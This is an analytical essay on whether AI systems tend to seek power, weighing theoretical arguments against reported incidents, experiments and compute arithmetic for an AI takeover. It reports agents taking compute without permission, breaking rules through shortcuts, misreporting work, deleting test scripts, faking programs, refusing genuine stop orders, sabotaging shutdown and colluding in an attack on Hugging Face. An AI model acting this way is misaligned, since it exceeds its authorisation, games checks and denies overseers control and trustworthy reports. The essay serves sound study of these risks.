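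Tarsney disagrees with Gallow about power but finds a similar limit. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent must choose between two abilities. It can rule out one outcome and leave the other three equally likely, or it can raise one outcome's chance to 50% and leave the others at one in six. An agent that likes every outcome except one should rule that one out, which makes a good result certain instead of 83% likely. An agent that likes only one outcome should choose the other ability, which gives it a 50% chance of success instead of 33%. Nobody can say which ability gives more power without knowing something about the agent's goals, and real choices often involve trade-offs like this.

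Thorstad objects to using the number of states to predict an agent's behaviour. Suppose the single shutdown state were replaced with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it might count sheep. If Dreamland had enough states, the theorem would imply that going there is usually the best choice. In the three-in-four example, splitting shutdown into ten separate outcomes would make it the best choice 10 times in 13. Developers could then make a dangerous AI safe by adding more harmless states. If that seems absurd because a clever AI would treat all of Dreamland as much the same as being off, then the number of states is not a good guide to its behaviour.

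Shuffling values has a similar problem. Thorstad imagines a person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. If these values are shuffled among the four acts, a crime becomes the best choice in three-quarters of the shuffles. But nobody would conclude that the person has a 75% chance of committing one. Adding more crimes to the list would raise that percentage without making the person more likely to commit any of them. Upbringing and character shaped the person's values, and training could shape an AI's values in the same way.

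These objections seriously weaken the theorems as forecasts, but the coffee robot argument still holds. The robot has a reason to stay on because shutdown would leave its task unfinished, and that reason doesn't depend on counting anything. It is uncertain how strong the reason is compared with everything else that training has taught the robot to care about.

### What the defenders reply

Defenders of the argument for catastrophe can accept that training shapes an AI's goals and still doubt that developers know what those goals are. Tarsney notes that the argument requires only that AIs tend to seek power by default and that developers have some difficulty being confident, before deployment, that training has removed this tendency. A 50% chance that the first superintelligent AI would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. Tarsney does not claim that the chance is that high,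 and leaves open whether alignment will be difficult.

Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but think it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Reinforcement learning could even strengthen the tendency to seek power. If extra resources helped a model score well on many training tasks, training would make it more likely to seek them on other tasks.

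Thorstad answers that today's models understand what people mean. Russell once imagined an AI that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone on Earth tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which rejected it and gave sensible moral reasons. This counts against the idea that AI will take every instruction absurdly literally. It is weaker evidence about motives, because a system can know what people want without pursuing it, and a model that rejects a plan in conversation might behave differently when its own task is at stake. Only experiments that put models in that position can test this.

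Gallow agreed with readers of a draft that the assumption of random goals was the place to object, but asked what other distribution over goals defenders would use to show that an AI will probably seek power. *The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid the problem by using none. It treats people's ability to override an AI as a disadvantage to any agent that persists in its aims, whatever those aims are. Even if this is right, it establishes only the direction of the incentive and not its size, and the outcome in the compute example depends on the size. An AI trained to value human correction might also see little disadvantage in being overridden.

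Perhaps the best reply concerns agents with a real chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome they like. Tarsney shows that the difficulty of comparing different kinds of power matters much less for these agents, because near-absolute power is better than almost every alternative for almost every goal. The penalty in the compute example may also disappear, since the AI could overpower anyone who might punish it. Such an AI might still hold back if it expected to do very well anyway, or if the attempt meant giving up too much. And if future AIs live in a world of many competing powers, where none of them can hope to dominate, Tarsney thinks that instrumental convergence may be of little use in predicting their behavior.

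The theory's warning therefore applies most clearly to an AI that already has a good chance of winning. So the dispute depends partly on how much an AI could do with a large supply of compute before people cut it off.

Seeking power does not always mean taking it from someone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are each so willing to defer that any one of them could choose all the toppings. Each has complete power over the order without reducing anyone else's. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not give way. Computing power is harder to share, because two users cannot run different jobs on the same chip at full speed, but people can often build or rent more of it.

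### Does a machine need a drive to dominate?

Many sceptics think that people fear AI because they mistake machines for animals. Turner and colleagues cite the AI pioneer Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador among the writers who raise this possibility. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) sets out the biological case in detail.

Living things must constantly maintain themselves or die, so a thirsty animal will travel a long way to find water. Natural selection eliminated creatures that did not look after themselves and gave the survivors inner guides such as taste, which makes an animal spit out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it. It also produced the drives to survive and to compete for resources or dominance. Language models did not evolve by natural selection. According to Heylighen, they produce things for other people and take their goals from users'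 prompts, so they have no drive to preserve themselves or rule anyone.

This is a good reason to doubt that an AI would rebel out of ambition or resentment, as machines do in many films. But the instrumental argument doesn't depend on either motive, and it applies whether a goal comes from natural selection or from a user's prompt. The coffee robot did not evolve and gets its goal entirely from its owner, yet being switched off would still stop it from fetching the coffee. The calculation about stolen compute also contains a task, some probabilities and a penalty, but no term for pride or a wish to rule.

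Heylighen's second objection does address the instrumental argument. Events in the real world can combine in so many ways that no physical computer could work out the value of every combination. An AI with a single fixed objective could not tell which combinations mattered, so Heylighen concludes that it could not pursue instrumental goals in the way Bostrom describes. Language models can cope because they have absorbed human values and knowledge from their training text.

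An agent doesn't have to consider every possibility to notice that more compute would help with its task, just as a chess program can play very well without examining every possible game. But an AI with ordinary human scruples would often choose not to take extra compute. So if Heylighen is right that models absorb human values, that is a better reason for optimism than the fact that nothing can maximise perfectly in the real world.

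Evolution might still matter indirectly. In *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?*, Cashmore (2026) agrees that people project their own drives onto machines, but adds that an AI that rewrote its own code to compete for resources could develop a tendency to preserve itself without having any feelings. If many such systems competed, those that happened to resist deletion would outlast the others. An AI could also pick up some evolved human traits from human writing, which is full of people who cling to life and power as well as people who behave decently.

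## Do today's AI systems grab resources or defy their operators?

Some do, though rarely in controlled tests. In one reported case, ROME, an open-source AI agent for programming and similar work, took computing power without permission during its training. A team linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba built ROME and described the incident in *Let It Flow* (2025).

The team trained ROME partly by reinforcement learning, letting it run commands in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) that were supposed to limit its network access.

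Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from servers that were training an AI agent. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by doing huge numbers of calculations. The team first suspected a misconfigured network or an outside attacker, but the violations kept returning at irregular intervals over several training runs. When the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its own records, the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code, and the logs showed the agent issuing the commands that led to it.

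The agent had diverted chips meant for training to cryptocurrency mining. It had also opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address, in a way that can let someone in past the firewall. Neither action was requested in any task or needed to complete one.

The team concluded that reinforcement learning can lead an agent to spontaneously take hazardous, unauthorised actions, which it called "instrumental side effects". It then built practice tasks containing hidden temptations, such as a chance to change protected system files, along with examples of how to complete the tasks safely.

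### Was ROME after computing power?

Power-seeking means gaining resources, access or freedom from oversight beyond what the assigned task requires. ROME's behaviour fits that definition, but this doesn't establish what caused it, and a desire for compute is not the best explanation.

Mining uses up computing power, and in this case it took chips away from training. The money it earns could buy more computing power, but the team doesn't mention any purchase, any plan to make one, or any way the money would have helped with a task. Instrumental convergence would explain the behaviour only if extra computing power had helped ROME with its objective, and nothing in the team's account suggests that it did.

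The team has good evidence that the agent's commands led to the mining, but it doesn't identify a goal that the mining served. The phrase "instrumental side effects" hides this problem, because an instrumental action is a means to a goal, while a side effect serves none.

Accidental reinforcement is one alternative explanation. A model in training tries many actions, including some it learned from text, and the internet has many accounts of people secretly mining cryptocurrency on other people's servers. If ROME started mining during an episode that scored well for other reasons, training would have made mining slightly more likely the next time.

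The training material could also have been contaminated. The team drew on more than 20,000 software projects from GitHub, and a project can contain hidden code that mines cryptocurrency for its creator as soon as anyone runs it. In that case, ROME could have issued the command that started the mining without having any tendency to mine. However, the team chose popular, well-maintained projects and describes the agent as "proactively" starting the actions, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

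The team's description of the incident leaves out details that could help to settle the matter. It doesn't include the number of episodes, the amount of mining, any excerpts from the logs or what the model wrote when it began mining. It also omits who controlled the outside address, where the money went and whether the episodes with mining scored higher. Payments to a stranger's account would point to contaminated code, but it would be much more worrying if ROME had set up the account for itself.

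The incident is evidence for one step of the feared scenario, because an AI used compute in a way its operators had not allowed. It is much weaker evidence that an AI would fight to keep that compute. The team reports no attempt to hold on to the chips, and an ordinary firewall alerted them to the activity. Experiments are needed to learn how common such behaviour is, because a single incident can't show that.

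### Breaking rules when the permitted route is blocked

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven realistic computing tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one, a team was about to run out of cloud computing credits. The model could scale back the team's services and request an extension, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. The instructions never suggested the shortcut, but the model could discover it by looking through the files and tools. A program checked what had changed on the computer, so the main results did not depend on the model's account.

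The researchers ran eight versions of every task, three times per model, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. The counts in this table follow from that total and the differences the researchers report between versions.

| Version of the task | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Baseline: the rules forbid the shortcut and the official route works | 4 |
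| Baseline, but with monitoring | 6 |
| Baseline, but with vague rules | 14 |
| Baseline, but success is critical | 4 |
| Baseline, but success is critical and the stakes are existential | 3 |
| The rules allow the shortcut, and it helps | 17 |
| The rules allow the shortcut, but it does not help | 1 |
| The rules forbid the shortcut, but the official route does not work | 37 |

In 54 of the 86 cases, the models broke a clear prohibition. In another 18 the rules allowed the shortcut, and in the remaining 14 the rules were vague. The prohibition was clear in 1,050 runs, so the models broke it in 5.1% of them. Of the 54 violations, 37 came from the version with a blocked official route. When the rules were clear and the official route worked, the models broke the rules in 17 of 840 runs, or 2%.

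This pattern fits the instrumental argument fairly well. Like stolen compute, a shortcut is more useful to an AI that is unlikely to succeed without it. When the official route worked, the models completed 98.9% of the tasks, so a shortcut could help little. Blocking the route raised the rate of shortcuts from 1.9% to 17.6%. In the two versions that allowed the shortcut, the models took it 17 times when it helped and only once when it didn't. A model that grabbed resources whenever it could would have taken it in both versions.

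Even with the official route blocked, the models avoided the shortcut in 173 of 210 runs. In the cloud-credit task, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reported that it was still 500 credits short and left the problem unsolved. GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, took the credits and wrote that the finance department would reconcile the transfer later.

Raising the stakes made no noticeable difference, but the researchers tried this only when the model had a permitted way to succeed. A model that can succeed honestly has little reason to cheat, however important success is. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether high stakes would affect a model with no permitted way to succeed.

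One task is especially close to the feared scenario of an AI seizing computing power. The model had to submit a training job to a cluster of chips before a deadline. It could request a larger quota or higher priority, or use a more privileged account that nobody had assigned to it. Three other tasks account for 73 of the 86 cases, and transcripts show at least three more in two further tasks, so the models took the shortcut in at most 10 of the 240 runs of the chip task, or about 4%.

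The cloud-credit task was among the three with the most cases, although it also involved computing resources. The other two involved overriding a maintenance block and tampering with the controls or paperwork on a machine about to be shut down. The models showed no particular tendency to seek chips, and the details of the situation seem to have mattered more than the type of resource.

The rate also varied by model. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro each took the shortcut in about 17% of their runs and together accounted for 57 of the 86 cases. GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 never took it. That is encouraging, but each model had only 168 runs. A model that takes the shortcut 1% of the time would have a nearly one-in-five chance of never taking it in that many runs.

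Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no coherent strategy against the user in the transcripts. They used three AI models to help classify the 86 cases, and found that 83 were attempts to complete the assigned task. In 74 of those 83, the model had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened a document setting out the relevant rules or limits. Some models also misreported what they had done. For example, Gemini 3 Flash described an unapproved transfer as "finance-approved". The researchers do not treat such statements as proof of deliberate deception.

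When the researchers repeated the blocked version of the three worst tasks with the two Gemini models, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Three simple changes each reduced this to 4 of 18: adding a reminder to report obstacles, spelling out the rule in the prompt, and providing an official way to report being stuck. The samples are small, but they suggest that some models break rules partly because they have no accepted way to leave a task unfinished.

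### Power-seeking on a computer of their own

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) gave models more freedom by making them administrators of a simulated work computer. The models had chances to take extra power but didn't need it to complete their tasks. For example, a model that had to create a restricted account for an auditor could also give itself unlimited administrator rights.

Each of seven models worked through ten tasks in a single conversation. The researchers repeated this ten times under each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks. In some conditions, they warned the model that they would terminate it if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. In some, they said they would check its work for cheating.

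An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, flagged power-seeking in 51 of the 2,800 tasks, and human reviewers confirmed 40 of those cases. After correcting for the judge's mistakes, the researchers estimated rates from 0% for xAI's Grok 4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other five models had rates between 0.28% and 1.54%.

The highest figure probably overstates the danger. Gemini 2.5 Pro could see the names of later tasks and sometimes started on them before anyone asked, guessing what they required. Azarm and colleagues attribute much of this to hallucination, in which a model makes things up, rather than to a strategy for gaining power.

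Other figures may be too low because the human reviewers checked only a sample of the 2,749 tasks that the judge had cleared, and the researchers assumed that the rest were harmless. If the judge had missed power-seeking in 1% of the cleared tasks, there would be about 27 cases beyond the 40. The judge did flag all 40 test runs in which the researchers had explicitly told a model to seek power, but such behaviour is much easier to spot than a subtle attempt that nobody requested.

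The threat of termination did not make power-seeking more common overall. Before correction, the judge flagged 14 of 700 tasks (2%) in the condition with no threat or warning and 7 of 700 (1%) in the condition with only the threat. Claude Opus 4.6 did respond to the threat by often going back to repair failed tasks when its pass rate was below 70%, and it openly gave the threshold as its reason. The researchers call this self-preservation, but the threat was itself a demand for better test results.

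Power-seeking was more common on longer tasks. The judge flagged 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. This resembles the effect of blocking the official route, since a struggling model has more to gain from an improper solution. But longer tasks also give a model more opportunities to misbehave, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's confusion may explain part of the difference.

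Azarm and colleagues considered cheating a more pronounced problem than power-seeking. After 15 turns of trying to set up a server, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 deleted the test script. GPT-5 Mini made a fake database program that gave the answers the test expected. Grok 4 Fast misbehaved least, partly because it gave up early, and it completed at most 43% of its tasks in any condition. But Claude Opus 4.6 completed between 75% and 81% of its tasks while keeping a power-seeking rate of about 1%.

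Rates this low can still matter when agents do many tasks. If an agent has a 2% chance of breaking a rule on each task, and the tasks are independent, it has an 87% chance of breaking at least one rule in 100 tasks. But real failures cluster in certain models and situations, and agents that communicate can fail together, so failures are not independent.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to find out how the evaluation was scored, which is closer to cheating on a test than to gathering resources for a rebellion.

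### Refusing a genuine order to stop

The power-seeking rates in *SysAdmin* don't count refusals to obey a security alert, the behaviour that most resembles defiance. During the runs, the researchers sent the model an alert that ordered it to abandon its task and included a code from its original instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused to comply in about 40% of its runs. Grok 4 also refused some of the alerts.

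The models gave different reasons:

- Claude Opus 4.6 called the alert a "social engineering attempt", meaning a trick to manipulate it. The alert had arrived as a user message instead of a system message, the channel for an operator's standing instructions. Claude argued that an attacker could have stolen the code from those instructions.
- GPT-5.2 said that it could not verify the order. In one run it asked for a signed message, although no procedure for signing messages existed.
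- Grok 4 described the alert as a jailbreak, which is an attempt to talk a model out of its safety rules.

The researchers could not satisfy Claude's objection because they had no way to send it a system message mid-conversation. Claude did have some reason to be suspicious, since attackers do impersonate people in authority, and an agent that obeyed every message containing the right code would be easy to sabotage.

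But stopping for a fake alert usually wastes some time, while ignoring a real one could allow serious harm to continue. In most situations it would be safer for a model to pause and ask for confirmation than to carry on working. An agent that ignores a genuine stop order out of misplaced caution is just as hard for its operator to stop by message as one that ignores it for any other reason.

The reasons the models gave may also not be why they refused. Grok 4's refusals doubled in the conditions with a termination threat, which is odd if the only issue was whether the alert was genuine. Claude refused at a similar rate in all four conditions, as one would expect if it simply distrusted user messages. With only ten runs per condition, neither pattern is conclusive. A better experiment would send the same order through a channel the model accepts. If the model still refused, doubts about the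 sender could not explain the refusal.

Ambiguous instructions have misled researchers before. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues point to *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues found that models often sabotaged a shutdown while working on simple maths problems. A follow-up by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda suggested that much of this happened because it was unclear whether the task or the shutdown instruction should come first.

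In all these cases, a model refused an instruction to stop, which is not evidence that it could prevent an operator from ending the program directly.

### Does reinforcement learning make it worse?

The ROME team linked its agent's behaviour to reinforcement learning, which could in theory strengthen a tendency to seek power. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) looked for this effect in OLMo-3, a model whose developers released copies saved at different points in training.

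OLMo-3 learned first from example answers and then from comparisons between better and worse ones. Reinforcement learning came last, on problems whose answers a computer can check, in areas such as maths and programming. The researchers gave 16 saved copies of the smaller version the same 76 prompts, about behaviours such as avoiding shutdown, copying itself and deceiving people. GPT-4o judged whether each answer showed the behaviour.

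| Stage of training | Answers judged to show the behaviour |
|---|---|
| After example answers | 25.0% |
| After comparisons, before reinforcement learning | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 (the peak) | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

By this measure, the full course of reinforcement learning substantially reduced the behaviour. The researchers tested a larger version of OLMo-3 at two points, and its rate fell from 35.5% after training on the example answers to 22.4% in the final model.

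The evidence for an increase early in reinforcement learning is weak. Most of the rise from 25% to 46% happened before this stage began. The remaining increase is six answers out of 76, and the saved copies just before and after the peak scored 34% and 38%.

The results also depend heavily on the judge. When Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the same answers, it agreed with GPT-4o only 55% of the time at the peak. GPT-4o flagged 46% of those answers, so a judge guessing at random would have agreed with it between 46% and 54% of the time, depending on how many it flagged.

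For the final model, the two judges agreed on 67 of the 76 answers (88%), but a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed just as often, because GPT-4o had cleared 67. The same is true of the copy saved after the example answers, where the judges agreed on 57 answers and GPT-4o had cleared 57. In both cases, the average gap between the judges' scores equals GPT-4o's average score, as it would if Gemini had scored every answer zero. Gemini may have detected almost none of this behaviour at either stage, so its agreement does little to confirm that the behaviour declined.

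The prompts also tested only what the model wrote, not what it would do. Alparslan and colleagues note that the fall could mean the model did less of this reasoning or was less likely to express it.

Training on maths and programming problems with a single correct answer may also give a model little reason to learn power-seeking, since avoiding shutdown does not help it solve an equation. ROME, by contrast, could run commands and had access to valuable chips during training. The OLMo-3 results count against the idea that reinforcement learning always makes models more power-seeking, but they provide little evidence about training in which taking resources would raise the score. To find out, researchers would need to record what an agent like ROME does throughout its training.

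### What "weakly plausible" means

Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 earlier experimental studies of eight properties that could contribute to an AI escaping human control, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible" on the evidence. The rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not how likely loss of control is.

Three of the researchers rated each study on whether it measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results were likely to apply outside the experiment. They rated each aspect as reasonable, needing caution or insufficient. If any aspect was insufficient, they labelled the study's evidence speculative. Otherwise, if most aspects were reasonable, they labelled the property highly plausible or highly implausible, depending on whether the results were evidence for or against it. If most needed caution, they labelled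 it weakly plausible or weakly implausible.

The researchers then combined the studies of each property:

| Property | Assessments | Overall judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible |
| Agency (pursuing goals autonomously) | 3 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring) | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible |
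| Goal misgeneralisation (learning the wrong goal from training) | 1 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (copying itself and keeping the copies running) | 2 | Speculative, because the studies conflict |
| Situational awareness (using knowledge of itself and its circumstances) | 6 | Weakly implausible |

"Weakly plausible" therefore means that some evidence supports the risk but has important flaws. A risk with a 50% chance and one with a one-in-a-million chance could both receive the label if the evidence for them were equally limited. The label for loss of control as a whole only summarizes the table. Uuk and colleagues did not calculate how the properties would work together, and they left out passive loss of control.

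The evidence on self-preservation shows why the reviewers were cautious. One study placed 16 models in artificial crises where a harmful action was the only way to protect the model's goal. A model that took that action might have been trying to preserve itself or just solving the puzzle. *Instrumental Choices* reduces this problem by including an official method that works in most versions of the test. The review does not cover *Instrumental Choices* or *SysAdmin* because its search for studies ended in August 2025.

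Uuk and colleagues favoured influential studies, and alarming results attract more attention than reassuring ones, so their selection could have made the evidence look stronger than it is. They also found that the labels depend on how strict the raters are. With stricter ratings, six of the eight properties would be speculative and only strategic deception would remain weakly plausible. More generous ratings would make agency and strategic deception highly plausible.

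Better experiments may be unable to settle the most serious cases. To get convincing evidence that an AI could escape and stay out of human control, researchers might have to give it a realistic chance to do so, and no responsible researcher would. The label could therefore stay at "weakly plausible" even if the danger grew.

The finding on situational awareness affects how to read every other test, because a model that recognises an experiment may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs that a model suspected a test in only 11 of their 1,680 runs. In 10 of those the model did not take the shortcut, and in one Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that breaking the rules would mean failing "an alignment test". Searching transcripts for such remarks cannot detect a model that recognises a test without mentioning it.

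The review covers only systems released up to mid-2025. The 2026 experiments include newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not the stronger ones that developers had released by December 2026.

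## What could an AI do with a large supply of computing power, and could people cut it off?

An AI with more compute can run more copies of itself, reason for longer about each problem, or do research that leads to a better model. The danger depends on how much work the compute can do and how quickly people could take the compute away.

### The arithmetic of copies

Once a developer has trained a model, the chips that trained it are free to run it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of active parameters, meaning the weights the model uses at each step, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. Running the model takes about 2N operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Training takes three times as many operations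 per token because the computer also has to work out how to adjust the weights.

Dividing 6ND by 2N gives 3D, so the chips could produce about 3D tokens in the time that training took, whatever the model's size. Suppose a developer trains a model on 30 trillion tokens in 100 days. The same chips could then produce 90 trillion tokens in the next 100 days, or 900 billion a day. If a day's work takes a million tokens, that is enough for 900,000 workers.

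The million is the least certain number here. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates it in two ways. People think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. But OpenAI's GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for a full day.

| Tokens per working day | Where the figure comes from | Workers on the training chips |
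|---|---|---|
| 240,000 | Speed of human thought | 3.75 million |
| 800,000 | GPT-5 on software tasks, low end | 1.1 million |
| 1 million | Round number used above | 900,000 |
| 8 million | GPT-5 on software tasks, high end | 110,000 |

All of these counts may be too high, because chips usually do less useful work when they run a model than when they train one. If they did a quarter as much, the count of 900,000 workers would fall to 225,000. The counts may also be too low, because a large developer has many more chips than it uses for one training run, and software keeps improving. The number of AI models that can run on a given set of chips has more than tripled each year over the past five years, according to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*.

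In 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running models, and GPT-5 was producing around 19 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI estimates that this amounts to about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to 300 million, compared with 2.1 million people at the world's largest employer.

Copies of an AI model share its weaknesses, so running more of them does little for tasks that the model can't already do. Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard that the organisation expects of its employees.

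Longer reasoning may help with such a task, but it uses compute that could otherwise run more copies of the model. If a model had to produce 100 times as many tokens to match a leading expert, the compute for the 900,000 ordinary workers would run only 9,000 experts. There might therefore be fairly few copies of the first AI to outperform the best people.

A developer could also run fewer copies at higher speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times the speed of human thought, using 6% of its compute. Each copy could do a year's worth of human thinking in about a week. The forecast depends on large gains in efficiency before then.

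### Could numbers alone be enough?

Holden Karnofsky argued in 2022 that an AI would not have to be far cleverer than any human to take over, though it is in many accounts of a takeover. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* describes a hypothetical AI that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do, and no more.

Karnofsky assumed that such an AI would take 10³⁰ operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations a second to run. With the compute used for training, the developer could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years) or several hundred million copies for a year. There would be more than 100 times as many copies as people in the US armed forces, including reserves. The copies could also earn money to rent more chips and run more copies.

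Karnofsky compares AIs with a large supply of computing power to a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. Most of us would find that alarming even if none of the people were geniuses.

The argument assumes that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and that they cooperate. It is meant to cover only whether they could win, not why they would attack.

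With present-day numbers, the 900,000 workers in the earlier example would do about 250,000 years of work in 100 days, less than a thousandth of Karnofsky's 300 million. The main reason is that he assumed a much larger training run. A model with 100 billion active parameters, which is within Epoch AI's range for GPT-5, would need 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train on 30 trillion tokens. Karnofsky assumed about 55,000 times as many operations. The smaller model would also need less computing power to run, which makes up some of the difference.

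The world's AI chips are equivalent to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. Epoch AI's central estimate for OpenAI implies roughly 15 digital workers per H100, so all the world's AI chips could run about 290 million. At that rate, Karnofsky's AI population would need nearly every AI chip in existence. But the uncertainty is enormous, and the ends of Epoch AI's range would give totals of 17 million and 12 billion workers.

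OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in two years, to the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If its compute kept quadrupling each year, OpenAI alone could go from 7 million digital workers to 300 million in under three years, even if efficiency didn't improve.

The assumption that the AIs would cooperate is harder to check. A common objection to Karnofsky is that many companies and governments will have AI, so their systems will restrain one another. Karnofsky replies that this doesn't help if the AIs share goals that differ from ours and are willing to work together. That is true, but he assumes the most important point, which is that they would cooperate. Copies of one model might well do so, since they have identical weights. It is much less clear why models from rival companies, with different training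 and instructions, would all take the same side.

There is a little evidence about copies that work for the same developer. In the attack on Hugging Face, more than half of the OpenAI agents that had been in contact joined in. This shows that agents can cooperate on a large scale without permission, though many may not.

### Can AI turn compute into better AI?

Karnofsky's AIs could be dangerous even if they never became smarter. An AI that could use its compute to design a better model would be a more serious threat, since its successors might find it easier to get more compute and keep it.

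Two tests published in October 2026 give quite different impressions of how close this is. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments in eight AI research tasks, in areas such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The model described an experiment, a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code, and the model used the result to decide what to try next. It could use one H100 for up to 40 hours. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same limits with the same coding agent, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

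The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with chip time as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025; before that, it doubled every 14 months. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

Models are getting much quicker at reaching a good result, but their best results are improving more slowly. Measured against the experts' scores, the quality of the final results has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, without speeding up.

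The tasks also came with a fast, reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two models on four of the tasks, the models' efficiency fell by roughly half. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop.

To look for original ideas, the researchers had an AI model classify 540 of the models' final submissions. It found none with a major component that was new to the research literature. The human submissions contained none either, so good results on these tasks evidently came from combining and adapting known methods.

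*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that did require something new. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper that neither had seen. In the paper's method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each of the two models had 3,000 hours of chip time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, adjusted for how much it slowed training. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced no useful improvement.

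Both models wrote reports that made their work look better than it was. They repeated almost identical training runs to get lucky results that would make their methods look better, and Fable 5 wrote that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. Epoch AI also tested newer models whose training data probably included the paper. These models did better but still fell short of the original, which suggests that carrying out an idea can be as hard for them as coming up with one.

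The results are compatible because TasteVal rewards a model for finding the best combination of known methods when it has a trustworthy score to aim at, while Epoch AI's test rewards invention. Epoch AI's standard is also demanding, because it compares the models with a human idea that succeeded and was published, and most human ideas don't get that far. The test covers only one such idea so far. In both tests, models were poor at telling a real improvement from luck. The best human experts in TasteVal began by measuring how much results varied by chance, but Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

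AI can speed up a developer's research without inventing anything. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, as Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot properly check the conclusion.

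### When would the improvement feed itself?

Better AI could speed up the research that produces still better AI. According to 80,000 Hours, much depends on whether doubling the research effort on algorithms at least doubles their quality when the number of chips stays the same.

Suppose each doubling of the AI workforce leads to discoveries that let the same chips run more workers, adding a further r doublings. If r is 0.7, an initial doubling leads to a further 0.7 of a doubling, then 0.49, then 0.34, and so on. The total, including the first doubling, is 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3 doublings, so the workforce grows tenfold and then levels off. If r is 0.5, it grows only fourfold. If r is 1 or more, the gains don't shrink, and growth continues until something else stops it.

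Estimates from past research suggest the value could be above or below 1, though 80,000 Hours thinks there is a good chance it is above 1. In March 2025, Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, modelled both the feedback and its limits. He found that the most likely outcome was three years of AI progress in one year, and that ten years in one was possible. If efficiency improved at its recent rate, three years of progress would let the same chips run about 27 times as many workers.

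This calculation assumes that the number of researchers limits progress. The 2024 forum post *Counting AGIs* argues that thousands to tens of thousands of people have driven recent progress, so an AI workforce at least that large should speed it up substantially. The post also warns that progress might stall at around human level.

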